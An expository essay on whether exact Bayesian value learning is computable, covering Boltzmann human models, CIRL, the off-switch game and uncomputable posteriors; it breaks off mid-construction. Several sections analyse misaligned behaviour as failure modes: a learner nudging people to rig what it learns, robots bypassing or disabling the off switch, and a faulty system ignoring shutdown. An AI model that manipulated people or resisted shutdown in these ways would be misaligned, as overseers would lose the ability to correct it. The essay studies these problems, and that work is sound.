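# Computability limits on exact Bayesian value learning, and what approximations can still promise

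## What would an exact Bayesian value learner compute?

A Bayesian value learner is an agent that starts out unsure what people want. It assigns a probability to each possibility, revises these probabilities as it observes what people do and say, and uses them to choose its actions. AI safety researchers study such agents because nobody has fully specified human preferences, and a very competent agent that pursues a slightly wrong specification can do a lot of damage. An agent that remains unsure has a reason to keep watching people and sometimes to ask them what they want. Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal builds on this idea by giving an agent a pool of candidate goals instead of one fixed goal. Assistance games also build on it, and model a machine helping a person whose goals only the person knows.

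Most of the theory describes an ideal learner that updates its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. For some models, no program can compute these probabilities, and for many others a program exists but would take too long to be practical. Whether a safety argument about the ideal learner also holds for a machine someone could build depends on which limit applies and how much is lost by approximating.

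### Prior, human model, choice

An exact value learner needs a prior, a human model and a rule for choosing.

The prior covers two unknowns. One is the person's utility function $u$, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The other is the world model $m$, a description of which outcomes follow from which actions. Before any evidence arrives, the learner gives every pair a probability $P(u,m)$. The human model then links what a person wants to what the person does. It supplies the likelihood $P(D\mid u,m)$, the probability of observing the evidence $D$ if $u$ and $m$ were the truth. (Where $D$ also includes plain facts about the world, $m$ supplies their share of the likelihood.) Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each pair in light of the evidence:

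$$P(u,m\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid u,m)\,P(u,m)}{\sum_{u',m'}P(D\mid u',m')\,P(u',m')}$$

Statisticians call this step conditioning. The learner then takes the action with the highest expected utility, averaging over everything it is still unsure about:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{u,m}P(u,m\mid D)\;\mathbb{E}_m[u\mid a]$$

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied this scheme to inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function scores single states, and the sum of those scores over time serves as the utility. They found the denominator hard to compute because it sums over every hypothesis. Their sampling method avoids it by comparing hypotheses two at a time, which requires only the ratio of their numerators. A learner that needs an actual probability, for example to compare with a threshold, still needs the whole sum or a set of samples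 in its place.

For the human model they chose a rule that later work mostly kept, the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(a\mid s,u)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a,u)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q(s,a',u)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a,u)$ is the total value the person can expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting well afterwards. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\alpha=0$ the person chooses at random, so the learner learns nothing. When $\alpha$ is very large, the person almost always picks the better option. Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the person's way of choosing stays the same over time, which lets the learner multiply the likelihoods of separate choices.

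The learner does not have to use the Boltzmann rule. A different theory of human irrationality just gives a different likelihood, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The evidence can also be people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours instead of a record of actions, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the same update for that case.

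### Tea or coffee

Suppose a person prefers either tea or coffee, and the preferred drink is worth 1 to them and the other 0. The learner starts with even odds, knows that serving tea results in tea, and models the person with the Boltzmann rule at $\alpha=1$. Under this model, someone who prefers tea picks tea with probability $e/(e+1)\approx 0.731$, and someone who prefers coffee picks tea with probability 0.269. Each tea choice therefore multiplies the odds on "prefers tea" by the ratio of these probabilities, $e\approx 2.718$, and each coffee choice divides the odds by $e$.

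The learner can serve a drink now, or ask first and then serve whatever the person names. Asking subtracts 0.1 from the learner's utility, so if the person answers truthfully, asking has an expected utility of 0.9. Serving tea without asking has an expected utility equal to the posterior probability that the person prefers tea.

| Tea choices seen | Odds on tea | Posterior for tea (value of serving it) | Value of asking | Best action |
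|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.9 | ask |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.731 | 0.9 | ask |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.881 | 0.9 | ask |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.953 | 0.9 | serve tea |

A coffee choice after the third tea would bring the posterior back to 0.881, and the learner would ask again.

If a learner will learn nothing further about the person, it can average its hypotheses into one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, among such policies, the one that does best for the posterior-average reward function also minimises the expected loss over the whole posterior. This follows because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so the average of the values equals the value at the average. After two tea choices, the averaged utilities are 0.881 for tea and 0.119 for coffee, so serving tea is best. But a learner that asks questions has to keep the hypotheses separate, because asking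 has value only if the drink served afterwards depends on the answer. A learner that had already averaged its hypotheses into one utility function would count the question as a pure loss of 0.1.

### What a program can promise about a number

The 0.881 in the table is a rounded value of $e^2/(1+e^2)$, whose decimals never end, so we need to define what it means to compute it. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, counted a real number as computable if its decimal expansion is "calculable by finite means". The modern definition requires a single program that takes any whole number $n$, stops, and returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of the true value. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates this with π. Once a program has printed 3.1415, we know that π lies in an interval one ten-thousandth wide, and the next digit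 will narrow that interval tenfold.

A computable number can therefore be approximated with a guaranteed error bound. Since $e$ is computable, and sums and quotients of computable numbers are computable when the divisor is nonzero, every posterior in the table is computable. A learner that requests accuracy 0.01 after two tea choices might get back 0.88. The true posterior then lies between 0.87 and 0.89, so the learner correctly asks.

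However, if the posterior were exactly 0.9, the intervals would always contain the threshold, however narrow they became, because a program can confirm that one computable number exceeds another but cannot in general confirm that two are equal. The program can instead stop at some small width and take either action, since the two are then almost equally good.

There are more real numbers than programs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, so most real numbers are not computable. The halting problem gives an uncomputable number that someone would want to compute, which this counting argument does not.

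The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. Running the program settles the question only if it does stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For over three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether that program would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does. No single program can settle all such cases. If a program H could, then someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then loops forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. When given its own text, D would stop exactly if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

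Suppose all programs that take no input are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $h$ be the sum of $2^{-n}$ over every program $n$ that stops. We can approach $h$ from below by running all the programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding $2^{-n}$ to a running total whenever program $n$ stops. The total climbs towards $h$ and never passes it, but the procedure cannot provide an error bound. If it could, we could wait until the total was less than $2^{-10}$ below $h$ and then know which of the first ten programs stop. Any of them still running would never stop, because stopping would add at least $2^{-10}$ and carry the total past $h$. The same method would work for any number of programs, which would solve the halting problem.

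Numbers like $h$ are lower semicomputable, which means a program can produce lower bounds that rise towards the true value. Suppose the learner had only such bounds on the posterior for tea. Once a bound passed 0.9, it could justifiably serve tea. But if the true posterior were 0.85, the learner could never rule out a later jump past 0.9, so it could never prove that asking was right. For that, it would also need upper bounds that fall towards the true value. Hutter (2003) notes in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* that a number with both kinds of bound is fully computable, because one can run the two procedures side by side and stop when the bounds nearly meet.

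Limit computability is a still weaker guarantee. A program produces guesses that converge on the true value, but the guesses can move in either direction at any time, so even the one-sided bound is lost, as Hutter observes. Bayes' rule can easily lead to this because it involves division. Suppose the numerator and denominator of a posterior are each only lower semicomputable, and their current lower bounds are 0.20 and 0.25, which gives a guess of 0.80. If the denominator's bound rises to 0.40, the guess falls to 0.50. If the numerator's bound then rises to 0.38, the guess rises to 0.95. The guesses eventually settle, but the user gets no signal when they have.

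Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, treat limit computability as the minimum an ideal model must satisfy for anyone to approximate it. They compare a program that computes a value in the limit to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer. Lopez-Wild argues that output open to later revision carries no certain information, which makes the computation useless. Leike and Hutter's view suits an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision, since from some unknown round onwards it will be working with good values. Lopez-Wild's fits a single irreversible decision better, because eventual convergence gives no assurance about the estimate available when the agent must act.

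### Four different failures

Someone who objects that a value learner "can't know what people want" may have any of four problems in mind, which have different remedies.

The posterior may be uncomputable, even with only two hypotheses. Suppose "prefers tea" has an uncomputable prior probability $h$ instead of one half. After two tea choices, its posterior probability is $he^2/(he^2+1-h)$. A program that could compute this number to within any chosen error bound could also be used to compute $h$ that way, so no such program exists, however fast the hardware. This prior is contrived, but *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) gives a less obvious example in which the joint model is computable and the posterior is not.

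Even a computable posterior can be intractable, meaning that computing it would take too much time or memory to be practical. Ackerman and colleagues note that conditioning is always computable when there are finitely many hypotheses, finitely many possible observations and computable probabilities, though perhaps not efficiently. Their example is one-way functions, which cryptographers use because they are easy to run forwards and hard to reverse. Given an output, one can compute the posterior over inputs by trying every input, but under the usual cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can even sample from it. Human preferences could pose a similar problem. If what a person wants depends on 256 yes-or-no questions, there are $2^{256}$ candidate utility functions, a number comparable to the count of atoms in the universe. Summing over them to get the denominator in Bayes' rule is infeasible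 unless the questions are separable enough for the sum to break into small pieces. Better algorithms or more hardware can at least push this limit back.

Neither helps when the data cannot identify the answer. In the Boltzmann rule, behaviour depends only on $\alpha$ multiplied by the difference in utility. A person for whom the right drink is worth 4, and who chooses with $\alpha=1/4$, picks the preferred drink with probability 0.731, just like the person in the table. Even an endless record of drink choices would not change the prior odds between these two descriptions. Yet they call for different actions. After three tea choices, serving tea has an expected loss of 0.047 if the stakes are 1 and 0.19 if the stakes are 4, so a learner that loses 0.1 by asking should ask only in the second case. Other evidence could settle the question, such as how consistently the person avoids a small loss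 of known size. Ramachandran and Amir used a probability distribution because of this ambiguity. In their example, an expert keeps returning to one state, from which chance either keeps it there or moves it to one of two others. At least three reward functions explain this behaviour equally well, because the expert may value any of the three states.

An exact learner can still reach the wrong conclusion if its human model is wrong. Suppose a person prefers coffee but takes tea six times in ten because the tea is nearer, and the learner's human model doesn't account for distance. After 100 choices, 60 of them tea, the learner's odds that the person prefers tea are $e^{20}$, or roughly 485 million to one. Even with exact and instant inference, further data of this kind will make the learner more confident in the wrong drink. Realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those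 the learner considers and has positive prior weight, would rule out this case. It is a demanding assumption in value learning because it has to cover the human model as well as the utility function.

Assuming plentiful computation and data removes only some of these failures. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning a utility function good enough for a machine to outperform people by their own standards, assumes as much of both as anyone could want, including data from placing people in simulated worlds with false memories to see what they do. In the discussion below the essay, its writer still expects trouble, because outperforming people requires a model of their mistakes, and whoever supplies that model may get it wrong. Also, if the computation can be arbitrarily large but must be finite, the assumption makes intractable posteriors feasible to compute but doesn't help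 with uncomputable ones.

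## Which safety arguments depend on exact inference?

Most of the safety case for value learning rests on Dewey's agent, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game. All three replace the single fixed objective of an ordinary agent with a posterior over utility functions, but each uses the posterior differently.

### A pool of utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, argued against plain reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises a reward signal, because the signal can come apart from what the designers wanted. Dewey's alternative is an agent with a pool of possible utility functions. Let $h$ be an interaction history, the full record of what the agent did and observed. The agent gives each utility function $U$ in the pool a probability $P(U\mid h)$ and scores the history by the average:

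$$V(h)=\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

The agent then picks the action whose likely histories have the best scores. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Value Learning*, which quotes the definition, compares the agent to AIXI, an idealised agent whose hypotheses about the world are computer programs.

The agent learns about people only through $P(U\mid h)$, and $h$ includes the agent's own actions, so the agent can influence what it will later conclude people want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies agents that score histories in this way and considers riggable learning processes, whose outcome the agent can push in a direction that suits it. Such an agent may knowingly choose actions that are worse according to every reward function it is considering.

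Suppose an agent's supplies let it score 10 by a tea-lover's utility function and 2 by a coffee-lover's, whatever it learns. If the agent doesn't interfere, the person will say "coffee", the agent's learning rule will settle on the coffee-lover's function, and the agent will score 2. If it uses up supplies worth 1 by either function to nudge the person into saying "tea", the rule will settle on the tea-lover's function and the agent will score 9. The agent therefore prefers to nudge, even though doing so is certain to lower its score by 1 under both functions.

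Exact conditioning removes this incentive. If $P(U\mid h)$ comes from one fixed joint model that includes the nudging, the agent treats a nudged answer as no evidence of what the person prefers. For any probability $p$ that the person prefers tea, leaving the person alone is worth $10p+2(1-p)$, and nudging is worth exactly 1 less. In general, an exact posterior averaged over the possible evidence equals the current probability, so the agent cannot expect to move it in a chosen direction. An approximate update that breaks this equality can bring the incentive back, even if each posterior is nearly correct.

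*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a related agent with a prior over a class of utility functions. The agent treats observed reward as evidence about the true utility function, so it relies on the same conditioning step.

### Two players with one reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which two players, a human and a robot, act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human sees, though both players know its prior. The robot does best by learning $\theta$, and the human by helping it do so.

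The main theorem relies on the robot's posterior over $\theta$ being exact. Planning for two players with private information in general takes an enormous amount of computation, because each player's best action may depend on everything that player has ever seen. Because $\theta$ is the only private information in this game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a planning problem for one decision-maker with incomplete information, which is still hard but takes far less computation than the general two-player problem. It follows that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's posterior. The robot can discard the history that produced the posterior, because an exact posterior keeps everything in that history that bears on $\theta$. An approximate posterior has no such guarantee and may have lost information the next decision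 needs.

The office-supplies example shows how much the players can gain when the human acts to inform the robot. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta=0.52$, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. Suppose the robot starts with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely and assumes the human chose the most valuable pair. It concludes that $\theta$ is above one half, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. Making 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human can do better by making one of each item, which gives up 0.04 but signals that the two are worth nearly the same. The robot then makes 50 of each, a gain of 3.2.

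The signal works only if the human can predict what the robot will infer from it. Exact inference on a shared prior makes that possible in principle, since both players can work out the same posterior. If the robot's inference is approximate, the human would also have to predict its errors.

### The off switch

The best-known safety result in this line comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. Only the human knows $U$. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the off switch.

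A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Deferring therefore yields $U$ in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is $\max(U,0)$. This number is never below $U$ and never below 0, whatever $U$ turns out to be, so its average cannot be below either alternative:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Suppose $U$ is 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $0.6\times2-0.4\times1=0.8$, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth $0.6\times2+0.4\times0=1.2$. The robot gains 0.4 by deferring instead of acting, because the human will stop it exactly when acting would do harm. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both signs of $U$. If it is certain of the sign, it gains nothing by deferring, but it also loses nothing if the human is rational.

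Deferring makes sense for the robot only if the human's decision to press the switch carries information. If the human pressed it at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 0.4, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike, which the robot has reason to guard against.

If the human is perfectly rational, the inequality holds for any probabilities, right or wrong, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes. The basic theorem therefore doesn't need an exact posterior. An exact posterior becomes necessary once the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in either direction, deferring in the example is worth $1.2-1.6\varepsilon$, which beats acting only while $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. That threshold depends on the robot's probabilities.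 A robot that is wrongly confident that the action is good will stop deferring at a lower error rate, and a robot certain of $U$ will defer only to a human who never errs.

For a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, the paper gives an exact formula. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, following the Boltzmann rule with $\alpha=1/\beta$, and let the robot's belief about $U$ be a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

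$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because their decisions track $U$, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. With $\mu=1$ and $\beta=1$, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 3 moves $\Delta$ from about −0.13 to about 0.6, so the first robot bypasses the human and the second defers.

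A designer could make every robot very unsure so that it has more incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this also made the robot less useful in a version of the game where it receives a noisy hint about the human's preference. The robot was most useful when its variance matched that of the true Bayesian posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that their model is limited because the human's decision is the only source of information. If the robot could learn about $U$ elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

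*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the result to a game in which the robot learns the human's utility function from stated preferences. It proves that a robot facing a fallible human stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about that function. A model that outputs a single best guess, as a standard neural network does, fails this condition even if the guess is good. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that is unsure of its own values: under broad conditions, pausing to refine them has positive expected utility.

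### If the posterior were exact

A machine that could condition exactly and instantly would, by its own probabilities, get the most out of every question and correction. Whether it would also serve people well depends on its prior and its model of humans, and several results show how badly these can mislead an exact learner.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the learner even more than exact inference. The learner can already predict what a person would do in every situation, and only has to work out why. The paper models the person as a reward function and a planner, which turns reward functions into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner observes only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function there is a planner that fits, since a planner can ignore the reward function and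 output that behaviour. More observation cannot help, because the learner can already predict every action.

The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and exhibit three absurd pairs that are almost as short as any that fit:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behaviour.
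- The person wants to do exactly what they in fact do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and fails at every step.

A learner that believed the first would see no reason to help, and one that believed the second would never correct a mistake. They conjecture that the pair a sensible observer would choose is much longer, because it has to record many facts about human bias. For instance, irrelevant digits from a social security number can shift what people will pay for goods, and that pair would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

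This conjecture is the weaker part of the argument. Physicists could build equally absurd theories, such as a "law" that lists every event that ever happens, but few of them conclude that simplicity is useless. A sensible account of a person may be long and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with informal considerations, such as disagreement between cultures about what counts as irrational.

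There is a firmer result about the sign of the reward function. If we negate the reward function in the sensible planner-reward pair and change the planner so that it minimises reward, the behaviour stays the same and the description is almost the same length. A simplicity prior therefore gives the two pairs similar weight, up to a factor that depends on the programming language, and no observation of behaviour can change their relative odds.

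In the tea example, reversing the planner means making $\alpha$ negative. Someone who prefers coffee and chooses with $\alpha=-1$ picks tea with probability 0.731, just like a tea-lover with $\alpha=1$. If the learner gives a probability of 0.9 to $\alpha=1$ and 0.1 to $\alpha=-1$, no run of tea choices, however long, can raise its posterior for tea to 0.9, so it will keep asking forever and lose 0.1 each time. The answers help only because the learner assumes that people speak truthfully even if they choose perversely. Such assumptions define what counts as a mistake, and the learner cannot derive them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative but don't consider the situation hopeless, because people constantly attribute preferences and mistakes to one another and often agree. This suggests that people share such assumptions and that designers might be able to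 write some of them down.

A mistake in writing down the reward function can undo the off-switch result. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a system that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one system out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That system computes the risky action's value as 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the human says and whatever its posterior over $\theta$. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and $\theta=1$, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other cases can add at most 1.9, so no human strategy can make the expected value positive.

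Adding an off switch that the system can ignore changes nothing, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. Carey then hard-wires the system to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one anyway, which raises the expected value to 0.9. This protection still fails if the system finds a course of action in which nobody can press the switch.

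According to Carey, a wrong prior causes the same trouble. In the off-switch game, suppose the action is really worth −1 but the robot's prior gives probability 1 to $U=2$. If the human errs 1% of the time, the robot values acting at 2 and deferring at 1.98, so it acts. It treats every protest as one of the human's rare errors, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Carey notes that the earlier theorems about useful disobedience assume a correct posterior, and that they apply only if the robot is uncertain about everything that could matter.

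How wrong may a human model be before the conclusions go bad? Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for a learner with unlimited data. The learner assumes that people turn reward functions into behaviour by a rule $f$, while they really use a rule $g$. It therefore settles on some reward function $R_h$ that would produce the observed behaviour under its own assumption:

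$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward function. The error is harmless if $R_h$ ranks all possible ways of acting in the same order as $R^*$. They proved that, provided the learner would rank correctly with the right human model, this happens exactly when $g$ is the same as $f$ applied to a harmlessly altered reward function.

Getting $\alpha$ wrong in the Boltzmann rule is harmless in this sense, because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. Other mismatches make the observed data impossible under the learner's model. If people always choose optimally under $f$, a single mistake can have probability zero under every hypothesis, and Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness excludes such cases.

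A ranking is either right or wrong, so this analysis did not distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all ways of acting alike. It found that very mild errors in the human model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

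The tea-drinker shows one way this can happen. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\alpha=1$, someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time values it 0.004 more than coffee. If some unmodelled influence, such as where the cups stand, lowers that figure to 49.9%, the learner infers the opposite preference, an error of 1, which is the maximum. The mistake does little harm if the person hardly cares which they drink, but it is serious if they care a great deal and choose badly.

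### Outcomes nobody has reacted to

Even a learner with a good human model observes people in only a small part of the situations it might bring about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have ever been in a situation that shows it. The problem gets worse as an agent becomes more capable. A music recommender can infer missing preferences from statistics about other listeners, but an agent that could cause an unprecedented catastrophe has no earlier cases to learn from.

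De Font-Reaulx proposes to infer values from other values. People want many things for the sake of something else, and this gives their values a structure that a learner can exploit. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes, by the person's own beliefs, to other outcomes the person cares about:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Suppose having the flu is worth −50 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 5 to 2, so being vaccinated is worth 3 to her. A learner that knows how she feels about flu can predict that she will want the vaccine, even if it has never seen her get one. If it instead starts by seeing her get vaccinated, it can infer that she wants to avoid the flu. An ordinary reward function might record only that she likes being vaccinated.

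The same reasoning covers the scorpion and many catastrophes, because they would damage things that people plainly value, such as their health. It works less well for things valued for their own sake, because the learner cannot derive $r(o)$ for a truly new outcome from other values. The learner must also infer what the person believes, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open what an agent should do when those beliefs are false, as when someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the reasoning assumes that people pursue what they value by means they believe will work. This is itself a normative assumption, though most people would readily grant it.

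### A target rather than an algorithm

Defenders of value learning can answer part of this criticism by separating the definition of good behaviour from its computation. *What is ambitious value learning?* presents ambitious value learning as a way to define the behaviour we want from an AI system, and leaves computing that behaviour for later. On this view, the definition can be hopelessly impractical to run without that counting against it. The essay explicitly sets aside the problems that arise when a machine acts before its estimate has converged, when circumstances invalidate what it learned, or when a search gets stuck on a poor answer.

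This fairly answers complaints about how much computation is needed. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, or Skalse and Abate, whose learners also have unlimited data and still go wrong. The definition itself therefore needs a better model of humans. A commenter on the essay suggests learning in two stages. The machine would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and would then learn the full utility function from the lives they go on to lead. The essay's writer replies that this still assumes a theory of human error, in which people are right about how they want their lives to go, but thinks it a better theory than most.

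*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic doubt, because a learner that is unsure which utility function a person has still assumes that the person has one. If some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them, no amount of evidence can reveal a true utility function, because none exists. In the same discussion, the ambitious value learning essay's writer had already suggested ranking all possible courses of action and choosing a utility function that makes the best one optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. But another commenter found "best" no clearer than "true", and someone who believes in incommensurable values would deny that a complete ranking exists.

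Benavoli and colleagues show that a person who cannot compare two options may choose differently between them on different days. A learner that assumes complete preferences will treat this inconsistency as human error, and so has less reason to defer to the person. Their remedy is to let the learner represent two options as incomparable. They also give shutdown instructions strict priority over every other goal, so that no gain on the task can outweigh them.

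Two papers from July 2026 do more than define a target. One of them, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), derives strategies that a robot can compute quickly enough to use during an interaction. As in the office-supplies example, the robot treats the human's actions as deliberate hints, not merely as efficient work. The paper argues that this makes the robot more responsive to the human, whether or not its model of the human is accurate, and reduces the overconfidence seen in robots that take actions at face value. If this holds widely, some of the benefit of deference doesn't depend on computing the posterior exactly.

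*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant learn near-optimal strategies when they interact repeatedly and each choose from a finite set of actions. The human must also learn by the prescribed method, so the guarantee still depends on an assumption about how people behave.

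## Can a posterior be uncomputable when its model is computable?

In the earlier tea-drinker example, the posterior was uncomputable only because the prior was an uncomputable number. Ackerman and colleagues proved that a posterior can be uncomputable even when everything that goes into it is computable. In their examples, a program can draw a hypothesis from the prior and generate evidence from it with exactly the right probabilities, but no program can compute how probable the hypotheses are given the evidence. A value learner in this position could simulate every kind of person it considers and still be unable to compute how probable each kind is given the behaviour it observes.

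A joint model counts as computable here if a program supplied with fair coin flips can sample from it, printing each sampled value to as many digits as requested. Conditioning is still computable if the evidence has only finitely many possible values. The difficulty arises when the evidence is a real number, such as the exact time a person takes to respond. The simplest general method of inference, guess and check, samples pairs of hypothesis and evidence from the model and keeps those whose evidence matches the observation. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Daniel Roy on probabilistic programming and AI*, Roy says that the running time of this method is inversely proportional to the probability of the evidence. That probability is usually zero for an exact number from a continuous range, so no sample ever matches.

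Bayes' rule in its elementary form then asks for zero divided by zero. Probability theory avoids this by defining the posterior for all values of the evidence at once. If $N$ is the hypothesis and $X$ the evidence, the posterior probability of $N=n$ is a function $f_n(x)$ that gives the right joint probability for every range $A$ of evidence:

$$P(N=n,\,X\in A)=\int_A f_n(x)\,P_X(dx)$$

Here $P_X$ is the distribution of the evidence. The definition allows $f_n$ to take any value on a set of evidence with probability zero, so its value at a single $x$ may be arbitrary. But if some version of $f_n$ is continuous, all continuous versions agree on the support of $P_X$, and the posterior is well defined at each point there.

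### Rational or uniform

The first example is a program that flips a fair coin. On heads, it picks a rational number between 0 and 1 from a fixed list $r_0, r_1, r_2,\dots$, taking $r_n$ with probability $2^{-n-1}$. On tails, it produces a uniform random number by flipping a coin for each binary digit. An observer sees only the number $X$ and wants the probability of heads. Since a uniform number is rational with probability zero, this probability is 1 if $X$ is rational and 0 if it is irrational.

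Every interval contains numbers of both kinds, so this function is continuous nowhere. No program can compute it, because a program must give its output after reading finitely many digits. If the binary digits so far are 0.0101010101, the number may be one third or an irrational number that breaks the pattern at the next digit. The function remains uncomputable even if we ignore a set of numbers with probability zero.

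A program can still be right on average. One such program answers 1 if $X$ lies within a tiny distance of one of the rationals $r_0,\dots,r_k$, and 0 otherwise. It errs if $X$ is a rational from further down the list, which has probability $2^{-k-2}$, or if a uniform number lands in one of the intervals, which the programmer can make as short as necessary. Ackerman and colleagues choose the widths so that the average error is below $2^{-k-1}$, which is less than one in a thousand when $k=9$. A posterior is $L^1$-computable if a single program can bring the average error, taken over evidence that the model generates, below any level requested. The posterior for heads is $L^1$-computable, but this doesn't guarantee a small error for the particular number observed.

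The same kind of discontinuity underlies an older result. In 1988 Osherson, Stob and Weinstein studied a learner that sees random draws from an unknown set and must name the set with the highest posterior probability. They showed that one computable version of this learner fails on sets that another program can identify in the limit. According to Ackerman and colleagues, Roy later found that the posterior in that construction is also discontinuous everywhere.

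### One biased digit

A sceptic could put all of this down to discontinuity, so the main construction does without most of it. Number all programs that take no input 0, 1, 2 and so on, and call them machines. Let $t_n$ be the step at which machine $n$ halts, counting from step 0, with $t_n=\infty$ if it never does. The model generates a hypothesis $N$ and a number $X$ as follows:

1. Draw $N$ with $P(N=n)=\frac45\cdot5^{-n}$, so that the probabilities are 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and so on.
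2. Run machine $N$ and print one binary digit of $X$ at each step. While the machine is running, flip a fair coin for the digit.
3. At the step where the machine halts, print a biased digit, which is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3.
4. After that, go back to the fair coin for good.

Each digit takes a finite time to produce, so the joint model is computable. The program can produce each digit without determining whether machine $N$ will ever halt. If machine $N$ never halts, the program keeps flipping the fair coin and $X$ is uniform.

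As an illustration, we can read $N$ as a person's type and $X$ as a measured signal from that person, though the construction itself has nothing to do with people. The prior over types is then simple, and the human model is a short program that imitates each type perfectly. The signal is almost pure noise, with a slight bias in at most one digit.

A digit that is 0 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2 makes the numbers with a 0 in that place 4/3 times as likely as they would be under a uniform distribution. The density of the signal for type $n$ is therefore

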